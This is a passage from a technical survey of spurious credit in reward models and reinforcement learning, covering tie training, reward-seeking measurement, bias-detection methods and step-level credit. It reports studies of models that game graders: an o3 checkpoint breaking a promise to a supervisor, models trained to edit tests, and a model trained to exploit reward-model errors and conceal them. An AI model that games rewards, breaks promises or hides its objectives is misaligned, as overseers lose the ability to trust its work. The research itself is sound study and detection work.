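The theorem establishes a permanent bias only where the model's formula fails to describe people's choices, or where a spurious feature helps to predict choices even when quality is known. It doesn't apply if people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and consider only quality, which means they sometimes pick the worse of two close answers. Unlimited data would then recover the true weights, with none on formality, because the model's formula exactly matches how people choose. Flawless labels would break that match, because the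 formula implies some mistakes on close comparisons.

A weight on a spurious feature does harm only if the feature's relation to quality changes after training. Moya and colleagues split the error in a new setting into error from limited data, which shrinks as the data grow, and error from the changed correlation, which more data does not reduce.

### Training on ties

They propose adding *ties*, pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and labelling one of the two as the winner at random. Formality can't predict a random label, so any weight on it makes the model's predictions on ties worse, and training pushes that weight towards zero. Both answers have the same quality, so ties don't push against the weight on quality. If ties make up a quarter of the data in the example above and their answers differ by 2 points of formality, the weight on formality falls from 0.17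 to 0.06, while the weight on quality rises from 0.36 to 0.39.

The researchers tested this by having Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. In training, irrelevant details such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees correlated almost perfectly with quality. In the tests, the researchers kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

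| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both versions with ties used more data than the version without them, but they used the same amount as each other, so the ten-point difference between them on the reversed test must come from the kind of tie. With the second kind, the model did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was removed. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do about equally well on both tests, so this one may have learned to count them slightly against a hotel.

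The researchers could easily construct ties between hotels because they knew what made a hotel good. One reader of their LessWrong post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, asked how the method would deal with answers that merely look good to a fallible judge. A quick judgement may correlate with true quality at 0.8 and a careful one at 0.95, but nobody can measure true quality directly. The researchers agreed that ties chosen by the careful judgement can reduce the model's reliance on the quick one, but can't improve the model beyond the careful one. The reader wanted to see a realistic test before drawing conclusions, which is reasonable because the language-model evidence comes from one small model and invented data.

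*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026) works out which ties are worth using. If *m* is the difference between the scores that the model implicitly gives to the two answers, the training update from a tie is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), so a tie between answers that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. Choosing the ties with the largest score differences reduced spurious reliance about as much as choosing ties at random, and it took fewer ties. For the creature words, a useful tie would be two equally good answers to an ordinary question that the model scores very differently, where one mentions a goblin and the other doesn't.

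### Does the model pursue reward?

The CoinRun agent learned to pursue a feature, the right-hand end of the level, instead of the goal its designers intended. A third possibility is that a system learns to pursue the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that it will. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

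Turner argues that a model can earn a great deal of reward without having reward as its aim. In the policy-gradient rule, the reward is a number that multiplies an update to the parameters, and the policy need not observe or represent that number. Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the behaviour, and that computation may be about pizza, coins or goblins.

Critics object that this covers too few systems. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target?* cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, a system that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction optimizes for reward. In a 2023 note, Turner limited his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan in this way.

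A model can learn one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without pursuing high scores in general, so the reward hacking that critics also cite does not by itself show that language models pursue reward. Turner's argument shows only that a policy can do without a representation of reward. A language model may already have the concept from reading about graders and training during pre-training, and reinforcement learning could strengthen computations that use it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

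### Measuring reward-seeking

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published such an experiment in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed.

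Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works poorly, because capable models may recognise a test. Instead, the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described the preference as fact. At first they described only one party's preference. That failed because models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing. So they set the grader against a rival, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards a Python style *f* and the rival prefers the opposite style, and the other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

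$$\text{gap} \;=\; R(\text{grader wants } f) \;-\; R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where *R* is how often the copy's code uses style *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the rival.

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, though the method could also be somewhat biased towards the grader.

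They then examined four saved copies from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

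| Copy of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy already broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing made little difference. The gap comes from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty. This suggests that the late model already assumed graders reward finished tasks. The pattern also appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

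Redwood Research, a safety research group, supplied two models that it had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style feature in short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points respectively. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

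These results are evidence against a strong reading of Turner's essay, on which policy-gradient training would not produce models that care about their graders. They don't settle whether o3 was a reward optimizer in his sense, though the promise test comes close to his criterion. When the late copy believed that the grader rewards honesty, finishing the task meant giving up the reward, and it broke its promise in only 9% of cases. But a model may also keep a promise for the sake of honesty, and the researchers suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes models that seek approval as a means to some other end. In another example, a user asked a late copy for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even one. However, the researchers selected that transcript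 by hand.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that the gap grew comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and that the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But they fine-tuned every copy on the same documents, so a flaw in the documents alone would not easily explain the growth.

They also argue that reward-seeking may be harder to remove than an ordinary spurious feature. A designer can move the coin in CoinRun so that running right no longer earns the reward. But a policy that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will earn the reward wherever the coin is, so training on more varied levels would not penalize it.

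## How spurious credit is detected

Finding which features correlate with high scores takes little effort. Showing that a feature itself raises the score requires an experiment on the evaluator, and showing that training passed the feature on to the policy requires evidence from the trained policy. Most detection methods do only one of these three things, and nearly all of them require a person or program to propose the feature first.

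### Counting features in scored outputs

The simplest method is to collect scored answers, label whether each has a certain feature, and compare the average scores of answers with and without it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive estimate in *RATE* and explain why it can be wrong. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also have more typos and sloppier formatting. The gap in average reward between positive and negative reviews then includes the effects of typos and formatting, so it can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

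Statistical adjustment helps if someone has listed the other features. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label a public set of 160,800 pairs of dialogues for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the reward model was meant to learn from the data. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were possible distractions. The study then fitted the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of the features, with a separate baseline for each prompt. Harmless dialogues scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones that matched them on the other listed features, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Before the reward model was trained on these pairs, harmless dialogues scored 0.85 points lower. Training reduced the weight on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

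These weights are still correlations. If harmless answers often end with a helpline number and helplines aren't on the list, the method credits harmlessness for their effect. The researchers also followed the standard practice of dropping any feature that the others predict too well, because the data can't separate the effects of such features. The method therefore can't help with features that nearly always occur together, like the check and the table in the earlier example.

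Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model scored the rejected dialogue above the preferred one in 26% of pairs. Some of these mismatches may come from errors in the human labels. Where the reward model's ranking differed from the human label both before and after training on the pairs, the labelling model's choice matched the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model's ranking had matched it both times. Both models could be making the same mistake, though, so their agreement does not prove the human labels wrong.

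### Rewriting an answer twice

Changing one feature and scoring the answer again separates that feature's effect on the score from the effects of features that usually occur with it. This is easy for a fixed phrase, but no simple edit changes only sentiment or helpfulness, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the answer and "change nothing else". The model still makes other changes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it was asked to change.

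Reber and colleagues designed RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to cancel such side effects. For an answer that has the feature, the method works as follows:

1. The rewriter produces a version without the feature.
2. The rewriter takes that version and puts the feature back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the first score is subtracted from the second.

For an answer that lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it. The score of the original answer plays no part. If a superscript + means that the rewriter added the feature, − that it removed it, and the signs stand in the order of the rewrites, the difference for answer *i* is

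$$\delta_i \;=\; \begin{cases} R(y_i^{-+}) - R(y_i^{-}) & \text{if } y_i \text{ has the feature} \\[4pt] R(y_i^{+}) - R(y_i^{+-}) & \text{if } y_i \text{ lacks it} \end{cases}$$

and the estimated effect is the average of δ over all answers. The average over only the answers that had the feature can differ a good deal from the average over those that lacked it, so an investigator should decide which one the question calls for.

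Take an invented reward model that adds 0.3 points for a cheerful greeting and subtracts 1 point for typos. An answer with both goes through the procedure:

| Version | Greeting | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 4.0 |
| Greeting removed | No | No | 4.7 |
| Greeting put back | Yes | No | 5.0 |

The greeting's true effect is the difference between the two rewrites, 5.0 − 4.7 = +0.3, because both are free of typos. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 4.0 − 4.7 = −0.7, which makes the greeting look harmful because it also includes the effect of correcting the typos.

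To test RATE on a feature with a known effect, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model, and added typos only to the reviews that did. In one case the original review scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. As they put typos into a larger share of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. In another test they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate of the effect of length changed with this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downward, and the RATE estimate did not change.

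On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The paper concludes that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. It also compares one model with another that was built to correct the first one's biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the correction was less effective than it seemed and may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

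The conclusion about length holds at most for the models in the study. Fein and colleagues' padding test, described earlier, showed that DeBERTa strongly favors longer answers. Length is also hard to test with RATE, because the first rewrite may cut useful content that the second replaces with padding. The difference in reward between the rewrites then measures the value of the padding and leaves out the value of the content that was cut.

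Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that makes the text more formal when it removes a greeting and more casual when it adds one would violate this, and the estimate would include the effect of formality. The second is that the side effects and the feature contribute separately to the score. If greetings raised a reward model's score only in carefully written text, RATE would report their effect in that kind of text, because the rewriter produces no other kind. No formal check exists for the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites and judge them.

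The method is cheap, with two rewrites of 25,000 reviews costing about $60. But it tests only the features an investigator chooses, and nobody would have thought to test for goblins.

### Searching for biases that nobody has named

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let language models suggest the features. They define a bias as a feature that the reward model scores higher on average, while a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it in most pairs. Their search runs in a loop:

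1. *Propose.* A language model sees sampled answers to a prompt together with their rewards, and suggests features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention bias, so that it does not simply recite the biases it has read about.
2. *Rewrite.* Another model produces versions of the same answer with and without each feature.
3. *Score.* The reward model and the judge compare the versions.
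4. *Select.* The program keeps the features that come closest to combining a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model writes variations on them, and the loop starts again.

Finally, three rewriter models from different companies repeat the test on new prompts, because they are less likely to share the same side effects. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything people would not mind.

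The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard reward-model benchmark at the time, using invented prompts on 20 topics. It produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The strangest candidate came from questions about politics, where the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. The record of the search shows how it got there:

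| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | Share of pairs in which the judge preferred the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

This line of features began with a typo that happened to appear in one of the sampled answers. The reward model penalized the first two features, which presumably survived because the judge penalized them even more consistently. A search that kept only features with a positive reward would have dropped the line before it reached extra spaces. On other topics, the reward model often, but not always, preferred extra spaces in answers to conversational requests.

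Another candidate came from questions about plausible events that never happened. The reward model favoured answers with a short quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected something broader, so they tested a feature they had written themselves, the inclusion of specific false details about the event. Including such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers with false details in only 15.6% of pairs. The search had found a real problem but identified only a special case of it, so people still need to read the pairs it turns up.

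A bias can also be limited to certain kinds of request, so an average over all prompts could hide it. Across a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B was biased towards only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it was also strongly biased towards lists.

To find out what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model by adding a bonus for opening with a word such as "Sure", for section headers, or for lists. They then added random noise to the scores and checked whether the proposal step suggested the planted feature. It often did, even when the noise nearly hid the bonus. This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that the proposing model was naming noticeable features, which any language model would think of, whether or not they went with high scores. Recall also depended on how often the feature occurred in the sampled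 answers, and was best when it was common but far from universal. The test covered only the first step of the loop, with ten attempts per setting.

The search also misses any bias that the judge shares with the reward model, such as a preference for a confident tone, because its definition of bias excludes shared preferences. A different judge would help only if it did not share the preference.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a model to propose explanations for a reward model's scores. This explainer receives a prompt and two answers, and describes what the reward model may have favoured in the higher-scoring one. A rewriter then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it, the explanation counts as a success, and training makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations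 like it. Requiring both results gives some protection against side effects of the rewriting. A rewriter that improves every text would help an explanation pass the first test but make it fail the second.

The best explainer passed both tests 48.44% of the time on one reward model, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o without special training. If the rewrites had moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would have passed. A judge using the same explainer's descriptions correctly predicted which of the two answers had scored higher in 91.56% of cases. A description can therefore be a reliable guide to which answer scored higher even when the feature it names did not cause the higher score, although clumsy rewrites probably also caused some of the failures.

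The explainer's output on 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, yielded six suspected biases, including padding, polished wording, restating the user's own details, and adding precise figures for uncertainty. He and colleagues tested whether knowing these biases was useful by inserting the features into rejected answers and training the reward model on the result. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.22 to 78.70. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so knowing the biases accounted for about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

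*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a similar search for text classifiers, in which every suspected feature is a line of code that returns true or false for a given text. A program can therefore check millions of texts consistently and confirm that a rewrite removed the feature. The search looks for features associated with a label, retests those associations on held-out data, and then edits texts to see whether the classifier's predictions change.

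The last step often ruled out features that the earlier steps had flagged. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the odds of a contradiction in the data were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither of the two classifiers relied on this pattern. Of the ten features that passed the statistical tests, one classifier relied on nine and the other on six. On two collections of film reviews, the researchers had enough examples to edit 5 and 8 features with strong correlations, respectively, and found no reliance on any of them.

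Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a set of answers for testing reward models, but ran only the statistical steps, without testing a reward model. Among the safety questions, answers with an apologetic refusal had 161 times the odds of being preferred. This reflects the benchmark, where refusing a dangerous request is usually right. The search is also limited to features that code can detect, such as the number of list items, so it cannot recognize flattery in new words.

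### Looking inside the evaluator

Researchers can also avoid guessing by submitting every token in a language model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt and ranking the tokens by the reward model's score. A test of ten open reward models found large differences between models with similar training aims, rankings that changed with the framing of the prompt, and scores that were too high for common tokens. But the search is exhaustive only for one-token answers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token answers, and padding or a confident tone takes far more than two tokens.

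Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal states. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features turn out to respond to something that people can name. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one with 16,384 features on reward models for safety. They ranked each feature *i* by

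$$s_i \;=\; \frac{h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+}+h_i^{-}+C}$$

where *h* is the feature's total activity on the preferred (+) or rejected (−) answers, and the constant *C* keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. The top feature, at 0.59, responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

This ranking makes the same naive comparison, but with internal features instead of words. A feature can be more active on preferred answers without affecting the score. Testing whether it does affect the score would require removing it from the internal state and scoring the answer again, as Fein and colleagues did with the direction for length. Shi and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the top features for relevance to safety and kept only the 32 with the highest rating, to discard spurious patterns that happen to separate preferred from rejected answers. An investigator looking for spurious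 credit would want to keep those patterns. Wang and colleagues tried early on to find undesirable features with sparse autoencoders and had less success than with rewriting, though they still think the approach could work.

The tool itself can also pick up an incidental feature. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of good reasoning in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward rollouts from GRPO training and trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's internal states as it processed them. They measured how well the two groups separated with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap completely and near 1 when they form tight, distant clusters. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that best told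 the groups apart.

The researchers looked for simpler explanations of two clean clusters of rollouts than "good" and "bad" reasoning. They found that 99% of the high-reward rollouts contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the others. All the high-reward rollouts closed their reasoning section properly, while 17% of the others did not. High-reward rollouts were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

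They then measured how often each set of cues ranked a random high-reward rollout above a random low-reward one, where guessing gives 0.5. On these figures, the presence of a box alone would give about 0.65. Box, closed section and length together gave 0.70, and a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.84. The internal features had therefore mostly detected whether the model had finished its solution. Part of the 0.79 also came from choosing features that separate the groups and then testing them on the same data. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text showed no such clusters.

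Nagilla and colleagues ran each experiment once, and their estimate for the three cues is very uncertain (0.70 ± 0.20). They also did not train a sparse autoencoder on unsorted rollouts of the same kind, which would have shown whether sorting by reward mattered. The warning does not depend on those details, because a detector that learns from reward, as from any other label, will find whatever accompanies it, including the form of a finished answer.

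### Auditing the trained policy

A bias in a reward model may never reach the policy. Wang and colleagues note that some of the text their search produced is very unlike what a language model normally writes. If a reward model favors three spaces between words but the policy almost never writes them, no rollout will earn the bonus, and training can't reinforce the habit. A policy can also exploit a flaw that the reward model's own data doesn't reveal. An audit confined to that data would not have flagged the weight on joint speed that made Tien and colleagues' robot arm spin. Investigators therefore have to examine the policy as well.

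*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., Anthropic, 2025) tested whether auditors could explain a trained model's habits. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and transcripts that presented these errors as discoveries. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five, and trained it to hide what it was doing.

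The model also exploited the five errors it had never been rewarded for. It adopted new ones when a news article in the prompt mentioned them, more than when the article described the tastes of, say, mathematicians. A list of everything the reward had favoured would therefore have missed part of the model's behaviour. These behaviours were much rarer when the researchers skipped the made-up documents, so the spread depended on what the model had read about reward models. The reward-seeking test of Højmark and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same kind of invented documents.

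Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd habits to the supposed errors of reward models and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters, training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters, training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and model, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
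| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found in 14 | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the data they received. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features of a sparse autoencoder became active. One of these features led straight to the documents. An ordinary semantic search for the same sentence would also have found them. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer, as if the model had begun to list what it should not mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. However, Team 3 had first reached the documents through an invented name that appeared in two of the datasets, an accident that would not help in a real audit.

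Team 4 saw plenty of odd behaviour but identified less than 15% of the habits and never found their source. It could not rule out that someone had trained each habit into the model separately. Access to the training data would often have settled that, because the examples did not demonstrate every habit. The model could recite all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study by name, but the team would have had to know that the study existed.

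The comparison between teams is rough because there were only four, they differed in size and experience, and Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and had less time for the second part of the task. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that the game may have been unrealistically easy for anyone with the data, because a small set of documents stated the answer outright. Ordinary spurious credit leaves no such documents. A tic that spread through lucky rollouts would appear in the data only as a phrase slightly more common in rewarded outputs, and no keyword search would explain it. An investigator would need the rollouts with their scores to trace it, as OpenAI had when it traced the creature words, and preferably copies of the policy saved before the tic spread.

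Concealment can also be stronger than it was in this game. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, using comparisons between answers instead of reinforcement learning. They tried to get a model to reveal its hidden behavior by having it write the user's next message or complete a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. On Anthropic's model, these two methods had revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. On the new model, after training to conceal, they revealed almost nothing.

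In a sparse autoencoder trained beforehand on the original Llama model, one feature became active where the model exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film for no reason. The same feature responded to the invented documents, which suggests that the model had linked these habits to the documents. But in the original model the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have pointed to reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who did not.

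## Finer credit as a remedy, and what it costs

Once investigators find a spurious habit, they can correct the evaluator or filter the training data, as OpenAI did with the creature words. Other researchers try to prevent such habits by giving each step of a rollout its own credit, to distinguish the steps that mattered from the rest.

### Sampling continuations from each step

The most direct method is *continuation sampling*, also called a Monte Carlo reward. The trainer cuts a rollout at several points, and the policy writes several new continuations from each cut. The share that reach the correct answer estimates the *value* of the text up to the cut, which is the chance that this text leads to success. If *V* is the value after each step, the credit for step *t* is

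$$c_t \;=\; V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Suppose a policy solves an algebra problem half the time. In one rollout it restates the problem, which leaves its chance of success at 50%. It then sets up the right equation, and 90% of the continuations from there succeed. Next it drops a minus sign, and only 20% of the continuations from that point succeed. The final answer is wrong.

| Part of the rollout | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Step credit | Shared credit |
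|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sets up the equation | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Finishes with a wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The shared credit is the reward of 0 minus the average reward of 0.5, or −0.5, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It penalizes the equation as much as the sign error.

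Step credit is closer to causal credit because continuations that start just before and just after a step share all the text before it, so that text can't explain the difference between them. A tic that makes up a whole step gets about zero credit, even if the rollout succeeds by luck. Under shared credit, the tic's gains and losses cancel only over many rollouts.

Step credit is still a noisy average. With four continuations per cut, chance typically shifts the equation's credit of +0.4 by about 0.3 in either direction. The credit also applies to everything in the step, so a verbal tic in the same sentence as the equation gets the same credit.

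Zhang's survey of credit assignment adds that a step's estimated credit depends on which alternative it is compared with, which policy writes the remaining steps, and which verifier judges the result. Continuation sampling compares the step with what the current policy would usually write next, and uses the same policy to write the rest. An elegant substitution therefore gets negative credit if the policy can't yet complete the solution from there. A necessary step that the policy always takes gets no credit, because the value estimated before the step already includes its effect.

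Restarting an agent may require more than the text. Suppose an agent picks one of two buttons according to a server setting that the log omits, and always succeeds. Button A might work under both settings and button B under only one, or the reverse. The logs would be identical, although A is the better button in the first case and the worse one in the second. Zhang uses an example of this kind to prove that text, actions and outcomes can be insufficient to determine even the sign of an action's credit. Restoring the server as well as the text would remove the ambiguity.

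A critic like PPO's avoids the extra sampling by predicting the value after each step. It learns from which texts preceded success in earlier rollouts, so its predictions can depend on incidental features. If a policy usually presents its checks in tables, the critic may predict success after a table that contains no checks. Zhang therefore treats a critic's estimates as proxies for causal credit unless someone has calibrated them against real continuations.

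### Going back to the first mistake

Sampling at every cut spends most of its continuations on steps where little was at stake. Samanta and colleagues, whose reset method came up earlier, go back to a single point instead. Their main version, Self-Reset Policy Optimization or SRPO, works as follows:

1. The policy attempts a problem until an attempt fails.
2. The same model rereads the failed attempt, which it wrote as a series of separate thoughts, and names the first wrong one.
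3. The trainer keeps the thoughts before the mistake, and the policy writes four continuations from there.
4. The trainer computes advantages among the four, as in GRPO, and updates the policy only on the new text.

The rest of each problem's batch consists of four ordinary rollouts. All tokens within a continuation still receive the same credit, but the opening shared by the four continuations no longer receives any credit from them.

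The analysis also covers an idealized version that always resets to a point with a clearly better option. If a fraction *p* of points have such an option, then, ignoring constant factors, this version needs *p*² times as many samples as random resets and guarantees 1/*p* times as much improvement per update. At *p* = 0.1, that means a hundredth of the samples and ten times the guaranteed improvement.

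The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, both trained on 400 olympiad mathematics problems. SRPO beat GRPO and the other methods on seven of ten benchmarks with Qwen and on six with OLMo. Resetting to a random point did about as well as GRPO, so the benefit came from choosing where to reset.

It is less clear that the benefit came from better credit for reasoning steps. On new olympiad problems of the kind used in training, the Qwen model scored 25.5% with SRPO and 25.0% with GRPO, while the untrained model scored 26.0%. The large gains were on other questions, such as those on materials science (39.3% against 29.4%) and physics (45.5% against 26.9%). Each figure is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation of SRPO's physics score was nearly 12 points.

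A coding experiment gave stronger evidence. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times as fast, although training and testing used the same 383 problems with different unit tests. Claude Opus 4.5 also marked the step where each failed attempt went wrong. About half of SRPO's resets came at or before that step, and at least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of those resets. For later resets, which kept the mistake, the figure was 16.3%.

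### Dividing a score without new rollouts

Judging continuations requires a verifier, and a reward model's score for an answer calls for a different approach. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Shuyuan Zhang, 2025) proposes SCAR, which divides the score among tokens or phrases by their *Shapley values*, a concept used in cooperative game theory to divide a joint payoff among players. A part's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

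Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to an explanation alone, 1 point to a flattering opening alone, and 5 points to the two together. The explanation contributes 3 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. The flattery contributes 1 or 2 points, so its value is 1.5. The two values add up to the full score of 5.

An answer with 20 phrases has about a million combinations of parts, so a practical method has to approximate Shapley values. Reward models are also unreliable on fragments, because they learned from complete answers. Zhang identifies this as the weakness of earlier methods that scored partial answers directly. But Shapley values also depend on scores for answers with parts missing, so the method still needs a way to obtain them.

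Other methods compare rollouts the policy has already produced. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features at each token with those in other rollouts for the same problem. A token gets extra credit if it resembles tokens in correct rollouts more than tokens in wrong ones. This raised average accuracy by up to 6.63% on mathematics benchmarks and 5.57% on coding benchmarks. The credit is finer than GRPO's but is still based on correlation. For example, tokens from a table that usually accompanies a correct check would also resemble tokens in correct rollouts.

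*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier to assign credit. The verifier for a flight-booking task might check that the agent completed a booking, stayed within the budget and chose the right route. VICT changes individual checks and recalculates the score to find which ones decided the result. It then gives extra credit only to actions that the log connects to those checks, such as those that changed a fact the verifier looked up.

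The researchers trained agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared VICT with GRPO and GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts.

| Method | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| VICT | 91.0% | 81.7% |

Li and colleagues note that a logged connection makes an action eligible for credit but does not prove that the action caused the success. Engineers also have to expose the verifier's checks for each kind of task. The method makes no correction where those checks fail to reproduce the verifier's score.

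SAEPO and VICT both add their finer credit to the shared advantage, so a tic that gets no finer credit still receives its rollout's shared advantage.

### The price of continuations

Comparing accuracy after the same number of updates is misleading if one method's updates take far more computation. Singh and colleagues compared GRPO with continuation sampling on equal budgets. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with numerical answers. For continuation sampling, they cut each rollout at five points and sampled four continuations from each point.

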